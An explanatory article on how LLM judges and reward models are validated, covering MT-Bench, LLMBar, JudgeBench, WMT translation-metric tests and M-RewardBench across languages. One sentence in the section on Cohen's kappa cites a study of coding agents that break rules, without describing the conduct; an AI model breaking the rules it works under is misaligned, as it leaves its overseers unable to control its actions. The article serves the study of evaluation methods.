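# Validating LLM judges across languages and model families

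## What an LLM judge is and how it is tested

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce far more text than people can grade, so researchers and developers use other language models to grade much of it. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score, label or rank text, usually the output of another model. The model that wrote the text is called the generator. Researchers and developers use judges' verdicts to rank models on benchmarks, filter training data, pick the best of several candidate answers and train new models. A bad judge can therefore make the next model worse as well as distort published rankings.

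### Judging formats

In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two responses and chooses the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" and published a typical prompt. The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but to disregard the length and order of the responses and the assistants' names. The model writes a short explanation and ends with A or B for the better response, or C for a tie.

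In one of their examples, two assistants had to work out the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, chose B, and in its explanation it added 100, 90 and 90 and got 295. The right total is $280, which GPT-4 gave when the researchers asked it the question separately.

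In pointwise judging, the judge scores one response at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10 in the same paper. This requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair when there are many models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But it can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. Either format can include a reference answer. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to math questions in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included an answer it had worked out beforehand.

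A reward model also scores responses one at a time, but it is mainly used to train other models or select among their outputs. Developers usually make one by training a language model on pairs of responses with a recorded preference, so that it returns a number instead of text. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes reward models and LLM judges as converging, since a judge's preferences can also serve as a training signal. Decision models, a newer type, return probabilities for the answers to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions without generating text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models as judges alongside current models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

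### Where the reference labels come from

Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluator, here by comparing a judge's verdicts with reference labels or with each other. A reference label is the verdict the test treats as correct. It can come from people's preferences, a flaw the test's makers deliberately added, or an answer that a program can check. Three English test sets illustrate these sources.

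MT-Bench relies on human votes about answers to 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing the answers. These votes show which response people prefer, but they are weaker evidence of which response is right. Tan and colleagues argue that raters facing a hard question may reward length and plausibility. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only the surface form of the two responses, and these reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could likewise reach a fair level of agreement with those votes from surface form alone.

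In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 response pairs. In each pair, the chosen response follows the instruction and the rejected response departs from it. They adapted 100 pairs from existing preference data and designed the other 319 to mislead judges. For the largest group of these, they searched a dataset for an instruction that resembled the target but asked for something different. The chosen response was a weak model's answer to the target instruction. The rejected response was an answer to the similar instruction, usually from a stronger model, so it reads well but does the wrong task. They then ran four ChatGPT-based judges in both presentation orders, discarded every pair that most of the eight verdicts got right, and checked the rest by hand.

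Two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 LLMBar pairs. Zeng and colleagues compare this with 63% for MT-Bench, which exaggerates the difference because the 63% includes ties. Without ties, MT-Bench's raters agreed 81% of the time. LLMBar's labels are still about as close to indisputable as human labels get. But they cover only instruction following, and the filtering made most of the pairs unusually hard for one particular model, so accuracy on LLMBar is a poor estimate of accuracy on everyday output.

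JudgeBench tests judges on pairs of responses whose correctness can be checked. Tan and colleagues took exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming tasks, and sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024. They kept questions to which GPT-4o had given at least one right and one wrong response, which yielded 350 pairs. Since the same model wrote both responses, style offers few clues about which is correct. The labels are reliable even on problems too hard for ordinary raters, but they exist only where a program can check the answer, and they cannot show whether a judge recognises good advice or a good essay. JudgeBench is also close to a test of problem solving, as GPT-4o did about as well at judging the pairs (56.6% correct) as at answering the questions itself (54.6%).

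Those figures are now history, as Subramanian's results from late 2026 show.

| Test set | Source of labels | Early result | Result in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | GPT-4: 85% (ties excluded) | GPT-5.6 without reasoning: 83.1% |
| LLMBar | Constructed contrasts | GPT-4: 77.2% with a plain prompt, 85.4% with the best one | Claude Opus 5.5: 91.4% |
| JudgeBench | Checkable answers | GPT-4o: 56.6% | Claude Opus 5.5: 94.7% |

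The comparison is loose because Subramanian averaged over both presentation orders, whereas Tan and colleagues counted a verdict as wrong if it flipped with the order. But Subramanian's more lenient scoring is unlikely to explain a gain of 38 points on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench figure has hardly changed in three years, probably because people disagree about those pairs and no judge can agree with all of them.

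### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. It looks high whenever guessing would also succeed often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With P_o as the observed agreement between two raters and P_e as the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label, the formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

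Suppose a person and a judge compare the same 100 pairs of responses, and each picks the first response 50 times. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick the first response in about 25 pairs and both pick the second in about 25, so chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 80 pairs, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

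When one label is much rarer than the other, kappa can be low even if the raters agree on most texts. Suppose each rater marks 10 of 100 texts as harmful, but they never mark the same ones. They still agree on 80 texts, all harmless. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.11. That score is fair for a judge that found none of the harmful texts, but when one label is very rare, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that break rules, reports a kappa of 0.85 between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators on its file-reading measure, and values just below zero on two others. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three LLM judges often agreed in one category only because nearly all the labels there were the same. Their average kappa across all categories was 0.118.

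Textbooks suggest a minimum kappa of 0.60 or 0.80. It is more informative to compare the judge's kappa with the kappa between people who do the same task, as *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), that human baseline was 0.801. The same paper explains that correlation is not enough, because a judge that marks every response two points too low correlates perfectly with the human scores but never matches them. Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance agreement to more than two raters, or to one judge's verdicts in several languages.

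### The 80% finding of 2023

Much of the confidence in LLM judges goes back to one finding, that GPT-4 agreed with people on MT-Bench more than 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly selected rater cast the same vote on a randomly selected question. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random voting. With ties excluded, the figures were 85% and 81%, compared with 50% for random voting. Using the random-voting rates as chance agreement, GPT-4's kappa is roughly 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without.

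The well-known figure therefore excludes ties, and on the first turn it is based on 859 of 1,343 compared votes. The comparison with human raters also favors GPT-4, as Zheng and colleagues point out. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The average also depends on which models are compared. Agreement was about 70% when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was far better, so a test set with more uneven pairs would have produced a higher average.

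The evidence is in English, as the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) stresses. An agreement rate describes one judge with one prompt, on particular responses, against particular raters, in one language. In another language, the judge may miss errors that it would catch in English. The risk is greatest in low-resource languages, such as Yoruba, which have little text available for training models. Judges often overestimate how well systems perform in these languages, according to the survey, and expert raters who could expose the problem are scarce. An agreement rate measured in English can't show how large the overestimate is.

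### Stability and usefulness

A judge's agreement with a reference does not show whether its judgments stay the same when something irrelevant changes, or whether people who rely on the judge make better decisions.

The best-known failure of self-agreement is position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Current judges are more consistent, though unevenly so. Subramanian found that swapping the responses changed 7.7% to 12.9% of JudgeBench verdicts for the strongest decision models, and 38.6% for a small one, Kev-4B.

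A judge's score depends on how the test treats verdicts that flip when the two responses swap places. Under JudgeBench's original rule, a judge that picks at random in each order would pass only a quarter of the pairs, and one that always picks the first response would pass none. Zeng and colleagues report order agreement separately from accuracy. In their results, GPT-4's order agreement rose from 91.8% to 97.5% when it judged both orders and then reconciled any conflict, but its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 83.0%.

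A judge can also be stable because it misses changes that matter. A judge that always returned the same verdict would get a perfect score on edits that should make no difference. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims, changing only the wording or format of some and the meaning of others. Human annotators decided which edits should alter the verdict. Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Removing a hedge from a tentative claim changed the verdict 21% of the time.

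In Subramanian's study, GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84.4% on JudgeBench and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. Subramanian then had each model score 16 responses to the same question from 1 to 100 and checked whether the top-scoring response was correct. It was correct for 74.4% of questions with GPT-5.6 and 75.7% with Haiku. The switch from pairwise to pointwise judging may explain why GPT-5.6 lost its 14-point lead, but someone who had chosen it for its JudgeBench score would have gained nothing in this test. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 picked a correct response 91.2% of the time.

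### How judges and generators can be related

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a name and usually much of their design and training, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Meta's Llama. The judge and the generator may be the same model or two members of one family. One may be a further-trained version of the other, or may have been trained on text the other generated. Models from different companies may also share training data.

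One model can have several of these ties at once. Vicuna, a generator in the MT-Bench study, began as Meta's LLaMA, and Zheng and colleagues trained it further on conversations that users had held with ChatGPT and posted online. Its weights therefore come from a Meta model and its style of answering from an OpenAI model, and an OpenAI model also graded it. A small version of Vicuna was trained on just 3,000 conversations, selected for their GPT-4 replies. GPT-4 gave it 5.95 out of 10, against 2.74 for the LLaMA model it was built on. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it scored only slightly higher than LLaMA, 37.3 against 35.2. LLaMA had no training in conversation, so much of the gain in GPT-4's score may be deserved, but we can't tell how much from these numbers alone.

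A judge's relation to the model that generated the test set can also affect its score. GPT-4 wrote the rejected responses in 47 of LLMBar's pairs, and Zeng and colleagues suspected this might give GPT-4 an unfair advantage as a judge. On JudgeBench, a judge can instead score lower on pairs built from its own responses, because the method selects questions that the generator finds hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of a second set that Tan and colleagues built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Neither case is quite self-preference, which is a judge's preference for its own output beyond what quality warrants. Isolating self-preference takes a different kind of experiment.

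Studies also differ in which relation between the judge and the graded model they measure. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) used one model each from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and it draws conclusions only about judges that grade their own answers, not about model families. Judges from different developers are also not necessarily independent. On RewardBench, an English test set for reward models, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of leading judges from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between two Gemini models.

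## Machine translation: yearly tests of automatic metrics against human raters

Translation researchers compared automatic scores with human ratings in many languages long before LLM judges existed. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, has held a yearly contest between translation systems since 2006 and has tested automatic metrics on the results since 2007 (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*). A metric here is any program that scores translations. BLEU, an old one, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a person's translation of the same text, called a reference translation. COMET and MetricX are models trained on human ratings from earlier years. An LLM judge needs only a prompt to compete in the same test.

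Several systems translate the same texts, and both people and automatic metrics score the translations. The organisers then measure how well the metrics' scores agree with the human ratings, which serve as the reference labels. The 2025 test compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems per pair. Twelve of the metrics were general-purpose LLMs, all given the same short prompt (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

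### How people rate the translations

WMT used to collect many of its ratings from crowdworkers. In 2020 it turned to expert translators and a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), whose scores *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes as more reliable. The expert marks each stretch of text that contains an error and records the error's type and severity. A minor error generally lowers the score by 1 and a major error by 5.

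Lavie and colleagues give the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" An expert might mark "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor one, for a score of −11. A translation without errors scores 0.

In 2025 WMT used MQM only for Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean. For the other 14 pairs, professional annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA). They marked each error and its severity, but not its type, and then scored the translation on a slider from 0 (broken) through 33 (flawed) and 66 (good) to 100 (perfect). Two annotators rated each translation, and the main results use the first set of ratings. Two translations tie more often under MQM than under ESA, because they often have the same error count but rarely the same slider position.

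### Ranking whole systems

WMT tests metrics at two levels, because a metric that ranks translation systems well may still be poor at identifying the better of two translations of the same sentence. At the system level, WMT averages a metric's scores over all the texts and checks whether the averages rank the systems in the same order as human raters do. At the segment level, it checks the metric's scores for individual translated segments, which are sentences or paragraphs.

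Suppose people rank four systems A, B, C, D from best to worst. A judge that ranks them A, B, D, C agrees with people on five of the six possible pairs and reverses only C and D, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking would average 0.5. Kendall's tau, a widely used rank correlation, expresses the same result on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

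Pairwise accuracy counts every reversal equally. If C and D are almost equally good, rating a few more sentences might have reversed the human order too, but the judge still loses a sixth of its score for that one reversal. The measure is also coarse. In the 2022 English–German test, 21 metrics had only 11 different accuracies, and five shared the same one.

Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) to solve both problems. It compares how sure the human ratings and the metric's scores are about each pair of systems:

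$$\mathrm{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^{h}_{ij} - p^{m}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Here N is the number of systems, and the two p-values come from permutation tests, one on the human ratings (h) and one on the metric's scores (m). Each shuffle randomly swaps or keeps the scores of systems i and j for each source sentence, then recalculates the difference between their averages. The p-value is the share of 1,000 shuffles in which i's lead over j is at least as large as the real one. A p near 0 means i is clearly better, a p near 1 means j is clearly better, and a p of 0.5 means there is no evidence that either is better.

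In the example with four systems, suppose p for C and D is 0.45 in the human ratings and 0.55 in the judge's scores, and the p-values for the other five pairs match exactly. The reversed pair now scores 0.90, and SPA is 5.9/6 = 0.98. If the human ratings clearly favored C (p = 0.02) and the judge's scores just as clearly favored D (p = 0.98), the pair would score 0.04 and SPA would be 0.84. SPA also penalizes unwarranted confidence. If people rate two systems as equal (p = 0.5) and the judge's scores strongly favor one (p = 0.01), the pair scores only 0.51.

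WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) in 2024. In the 2025 data, it gave nearly the same scores as plain pairwise accuracy but sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10. Its useful range starts at around 0.5, because a judge that finds no difference between any two systems still earns at least half a point for every pair. A perfect score is unattainable on average because the human ratings are noisy. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends publishing an estimate of the highest score a metric could achieve.

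### Ties between single translations

Ties are rare between whole systems but common between single translations. In the 2022 English–German data, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source had equal MQM scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Metrics differ widely in how often they produce ties. Deutsch and colleagues found ties in 0.7% of pairs for MetricX, which returns long decimal numbers, and in 69.6% for GEMBA-GPT-4, an early LLM judge that usually returned one of a few round scores.

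The versions of Kendall's tau that WMT had used gave no credit for a correct tie. A variant from 2010 also penalised a metric as heavily for tying two translations that people had rated differently as for ranking them the wrong way round. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations, which form 15 pairs:

| | Scores | Correct pairs, ties included | Tau-b (WMT 2021–2022) | Tau variant of 2010 |
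|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | | |
| Metric A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 14 of 15 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Metric B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 of 15 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Metric A makes one mistake, while Metric B gives different scores to four translations that people rated the same. Tau-b gives the two metrics nearly the same score, and the 2010 variant gives Metric B a perfect one. The choice of formula also changed how good an LLM judge seemed on real data, where GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked first of 18 metrics in English–German under tau-b and fifteenth under the 2010 variant.

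Tau-b is also undefined when all the translations of a source get the same score, and WMT left those sources out of its averages. A metric could thus raise its average by giving equal scores to all the translations of a hard source. MaTESe, a metric with many ties, averaged 0.281 to MetricX's 0.270, but its average covered 773 sources and MetricX's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sources, MetricX averaged 0.296.

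Deutsch and colleagues replaced tau with the share of pairs that a metric gets right, counting ties:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

C is the number of pairs that people and the metric rank the same way, and D is the number they rank in opposite ways. T is the number of ties, which can be in the human ratings only (h), in the metric's scores only (m), or in both (hm).

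On its own, this formula would be unfair to metrics with long decimal scores, because those scores almost never tie. Tie calibration corrects this by treating two scores as equal if they differ by less than some threshold. A program tries the possible thresholds and keeps the one that gives the metric its highest accuracy. For Metric B in the table, counting scores that differ by 1 as ties fixes three missed ties but turns two correct rankings into false ties, raising its correct pairs from 9 to 10. No threshold does better, and Metric A stays well ahead. With calibration, GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked sixth in English–German.

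The best threshold may not carry over to other data. For Chinese–English, human raters tied 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and the threshold from one year worked badly in the other. The measure isn't used everywhere yet. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* (2026) uses SPA for systems but still uses tau-b for single segments.

### Sentinel metrics

WMT ranks metrics by their agreement with human raters, but nobody knows the true ranking to check the result against. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) therefore tested the ranking method by including three "sentinel" metrics that can't be good. A high rank for any of them would indicate a flaw in the method. All three were trained on WMT's human ratings, but one receives only the source text, one only the reference translation, and one only the translation being scored.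 The first two have no information about the translation they score, and the third can detect clumsy wording but not a wrong meaning.

In the 2023 Chinese–English test, the source-only sentinel ranked fourth when Perrella and colleagues correlated all the scores with all the human ratings at once. GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge built on GPT-4, ranked seventh, below all three sentinels. The sentinels had learned which texts are hard to translate. For instance, a sentence full of names tends to get worse translations, so a metric can predict low ratings for those translations without reading them.

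That shortcut stops working when the test compares only translations of the same source. With this grouping, the source-only sentinel fell to the bottom and GEMBA-MQM rose to a tie for first. The old procedure had favoured metrics trained on human ratings, which could have learned the same shortcut, over LLM judges without that training. WMT's segment-level accuracy now compares only translations of the same source.

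Perrella and colleagues also found that the test favoured metrics with continuous scores, and they recommend against choosing the tie threshold on the test data. Deutsch and colleagues had defended that practice, arguing that a threshold from other data may not fit and would then make the comparison less fair. Sentinels have since become a standard check on new measures. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), for example, uses them to assess a proposed alternative for single segments.

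### LLM judges and trained metrics in 2025

LLM judges were the best at ranking systems in 2025. Averaged over the 14 language pairs with reference translations, GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 on SPA and Claude 4 scored 0.833, against 0.711 for MetricX-25 and 0.709 for the 2022 version of COMET. On single translations, MetricX-25 did better than both LLMs, with an accuracy of 0.530 against 0.489 for GPT-4.1 and 0.352 for Claude 4. GPT-4.1 scored slightly below the sentinel that receives only the translation (0.494).

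The table compares GPT-4.1 and MetricX-25 in every language pair. The last column shows the segment-level accuracy of the source-only sentinel, which gives all translations of a source the same score. The sentinel can be right only when human raters tied two translations, so its accuracy is a good estimate of how often they did.

| Language pair | Systems (SPA): GPT-4.1 | Systems (SPA): MetricX-25 | Segments (accuracy): GPT-4.1 | Segments (accuracy): MetricX-25 | Pairs tied by people |
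|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–German | 0.899 | 0.773 | 0.464 | 0.539 | 14% |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 0.847 | 0.823 | 0.404 | 0.528 | 17% |
| English–Bhojpuri | 0.777 | 0.647 | 0.563 | 0.552 | 14% |
| English–Chinese | 0.798 | 0.716 | 0.415 | 0.504 | 18% |
| English–Czech | 0.869 | 0.744 | 0.469 | 0.551 | 12% |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 0.868 | 0.364 | 0.531 | 0.370 | 37% |
| English–Estonian | 0.840 | 0.751 | 0.522 | 0.597 | 14% |
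| English–Icelandic | 0.929 | 0.858 | 0.660 | 0.692 | 13% |
| English–Italian | 0.840 | 0.728 | 0.450 | 0.539 | 17% |
| English–Japanese | 0.761 | 0.522 | 0.454 | 0.496 | 16% |
| English–Korean | 0.877 | 0.852 | 0.503 | 0.456 | 46% |
| English–Maasai | 0.610 | 0.437 | 0.543 | 0.489 | 49% |
| English–Russian | 0.816 | 0.680 | 0.458 | 0.545 | 14% |
| English–Serbian | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.506 | 0.583 | 17% |
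| English–Ukrainian | 0.781 | 0.693 | 0.434 | 0.543 | 15% |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.940 | 0.719 | 0.464 | 0.470 | 24% |

GPT-4.1 ranked systems better than MetricX-25 in all 16 language pairs, but MetricX-25 ranked single translations better in 12. Coarse scores probably explain much of this difference. The prompt asked the LLMs for one whole number and described only the values 0, 33, 66 and 100, which encourages a judge to give many translations the same score. Tie calibration can add ties but can't break existing ones. In English–Czech, where human raters rarely gave two translations the same score, Claude 4's segment accuracy was 0.281, while a random ranking would have scored about 0.44. Poor understanding of Czech can hardly explain this, because Claude 4 was among the best at ranking the systems (0.880).

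Other LLM judges did better on single translations. GEMBA-v2 scored 0.533 with GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model than GPT-4.1. TASER, which uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 0.549 when given a reference translation. The weak segment-level result is therefore due to the plain prompt at least as much as to any general weakness of LLM judges.

However, YiSi-1 (0.558) and chrF (0.554) had the highest segment-level scores. These older metrics only measure how similar a translation is to the reference, which chrF does by counting shared sequences of letters. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and mention harder and longer texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages as possible causes. The selection of texts may also have contributed, because people rated only the half that the systems had translated most differently, and the organisers used chrF to measure those differences.

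Another possible cause is that developers tune some translation systems to score well on popular metrics. When Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level test without the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25 from 0.711 to 0.756, while GPT-4.1 fell from 0.849 to 0.840. LLM judges may not keep this advantage, since developers may already be optimising systems against them too, as the WMT organisers note in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025).

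Some systems wrote in the wrong language variety or script: standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic script. This may be why MetricX-25 ranked the Egyptian Arabic systems worse than chance. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could identify translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of bad translations found with the share of flagged translations that were actually bad, and gave each metric its best possible cut-off. For Bhojpuri, the second human annotator scored 78%, Claude 4 61% and GPT-4.1 39%. For Egyptian Arabic, the annotator scored 98% and GPT-4.1 84%. Claude 4 scored 77%, only one point above the source-only sentinel, which had no access to the translations. For Icelandic, GPT-4.1 scored higher than the second annotator, 54% against 46%.

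GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 are now several generations old, so the gap between LLM judges and trained metrics may have changed. WMT (2026) continued the test, giving more weight to judging translations in context.

### What a score means in different languages

The same accuracy can mean different things in different language pairs. A judge that called every two translations a tie would score about 0.12 in English–Czech and 0.49 in English–Maasai, because human raters tied far more of the Maasai translations. MetricX-25's score of 0.489 in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, therefore shows no ability to tell better translations from worse ones. In Czech, the same score would beat random ranking. Averages over languages hide this difference because they combine scores with different baselines.

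The Maasai results are weak for LLM judges too. On single translations, GPT-4.1 scored 0.543 and Claude 4 scored 0.555, a little above the 0.49 that can be reached without any judgment. Against the second annotator's ratings, GPT-4.1 lost its small lead and scored 0.673, the same as MetricX-25 and the source-only sentinel. At the system level, GPT-4.1's SPA was 0.610, its lowest for any language pair, compared with 0.546 for the source-only sentinel.

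A metric's own scores are not comparable between languages either. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations whose quality the researchers had matched across languages. The metrics still gave some languages higher scores than others, and simple averages of their scores did not agree with human judgment. The researchers propose rescaling the scores so that their distributions match across languages. Trained metrics can also pick up a bias from their training data. If most of the translations into a language were bad, a metric may keep scoring that language low after the translations have improved.

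The same lead in points also means different things for different judges. Across the 14 language pairs with references, a lead of 6.1 points on GPT-4.1's 0-to-100 scale meant an 80% chance that the human ratings also differed significantly, while 3.7 points were enough on Claude 4's scores. Because these thresholds pool all 14 pairs, they can be wrong for any single pair, and Lavie and colleagues warn against using them in place of significance tests or human ratings.

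## M-RewardBench: an English test set translated into 23 languages

M-RewardBench is an English test set, RewardBench, translated into 23 languages. Every language has the same questions, the same pairs of responses and the same chance score of 50%. This makes its scores easier to compare between languages than WMT's, partly because WMT's human raters tie far more translations in some languages than in others. If a judge does worse on M-RewardBench in Hindi than in English, either it handled the Hindi text less well or the translation damaged the pairs.

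### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled 2,985 triples, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The measure is accuracy, and a reward model gets a triple right if the chosen response scores higher. The triples fall into four categories:

| Category | RewardBench | M-RewardBench, per language | Difference between chosen and rejected response |
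|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 296 | Usually a strong model's answer against a much weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 407 | Mostly LLMBar: follows the instruction, or reads well but departs from it |
| Safety | 740 | 736 | Refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, or fails to |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 1,430 | Correct mathematics or code, or a version with errors |

RewardBench covers three types of model. The first is the LLM judge. The second, the classifier reward model, is the usual kind of reward model, trained so that its scores r predict which response people prefer:

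$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer the first response. The third type, the implicit reward model, is a chat model trained directly on preference pairs, by a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Its score depends on how much more likely it is to write the response than the model it started from:

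$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

π is the trained model, π_ref the starting model and β a constant. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, whereas the first version reused prompts from public benchmarks. In five of the six categories, the model must pick the one correct response among four, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. The sixth category, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences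 among the right ones.

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The new format could account for much of the drop. A model that picks the better of two responses 90% of the time would pick the best response over all three rejected ones only 73% of the time, if the three comparisons were independent. The best score in 2025 was 84.1%, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0% for a judge built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.

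Malik and colleagues also checked whether a high RewardBench 2 score predicts usefulness. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other benchmarks. The accuracy of the picked answers correlated with the score at 0.87. The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train chat models. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similar chat models, and results dropped sharply when the reward model and the chat model started from different models. Sharing a starting model can therefore help in training, even though it may bias evaluation.

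### How the translated set was made

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated the original RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. Chinese is counted twice, in simplified and traditional characters. The other languages include German, Russian, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. Low-resource languages such as Yoruba are missing.

After people checked the translations, the researchers removed 116 triples, leaving 2,869 per language. Some of the removed prompts only made sense in English. One asked for two rhymes for "moon", and the chosen response was "soon" and "loon". In German these words become *Mond*, *bald* and *Seetaucher*, which don't rhyme, so the chosen response is no longer right. Another asked for grammar corrections to an English sentence, and the chosen response removed a comma. The researchers also removed tasks about Excel functions and software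 documentation, which machine translation handled poorly.

M-RewardBench also has a part that doesn't depend on translated labels. It uses source texts from earlier WMT tests, each with five translations that people had rated from 1 to 6. An easy pair is the best and worst translation of a text, and a hard pair is two of the other three with similar ratings. There are 100 easy and 100 hard pairs for each of four directions: German to English, Chinese to English, and the reverse of each. GPT-4o chose the better translation in 87% to 98% of easy pairs and 61% to 80% of hard ones. Each score is based on only 100 pairs, so the margin of error at 61% is about 10 points, and small differences between directions could be due to chance.

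### Results for the models of 2024

Gureja and colleagues tested 25 reward models, all from 2024 or earlier. They gave the LLM judges an English prompt that named the language of the question and the expected response. On average, LLM judges scored about 3% lower in the other languages than in English, while classifier and implicit reward models scored over 8% lower. The largest drop was 6% for an LLM judge and more than 13% for the other two types. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 83.5%, and its scores ranged from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. Tülu 2 13B DPO, an implicit reward model, ranged from 57.5% in Persian to 73.6% in German.

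The category results show where the two groups differ. These are the average drops in points for the ten best models, calculated from the published drop of each model:

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven LLM judges | 1.7 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Three other reward models | 17.1 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 3.4 |

The LLM judges lost little on Chat, where one response is usually much better, and most on Chat Hard, where they have to notice a small departure from the instruction. The other models often failed even on the easy pairs, probably because their training data was mostly English. Both groups lost least on Reasoning. Code and formulas look much the same in every language, so the Reasoning pairs, which make up half of the test set, may be a poor test of how well a judge reads Hindi or Greek.

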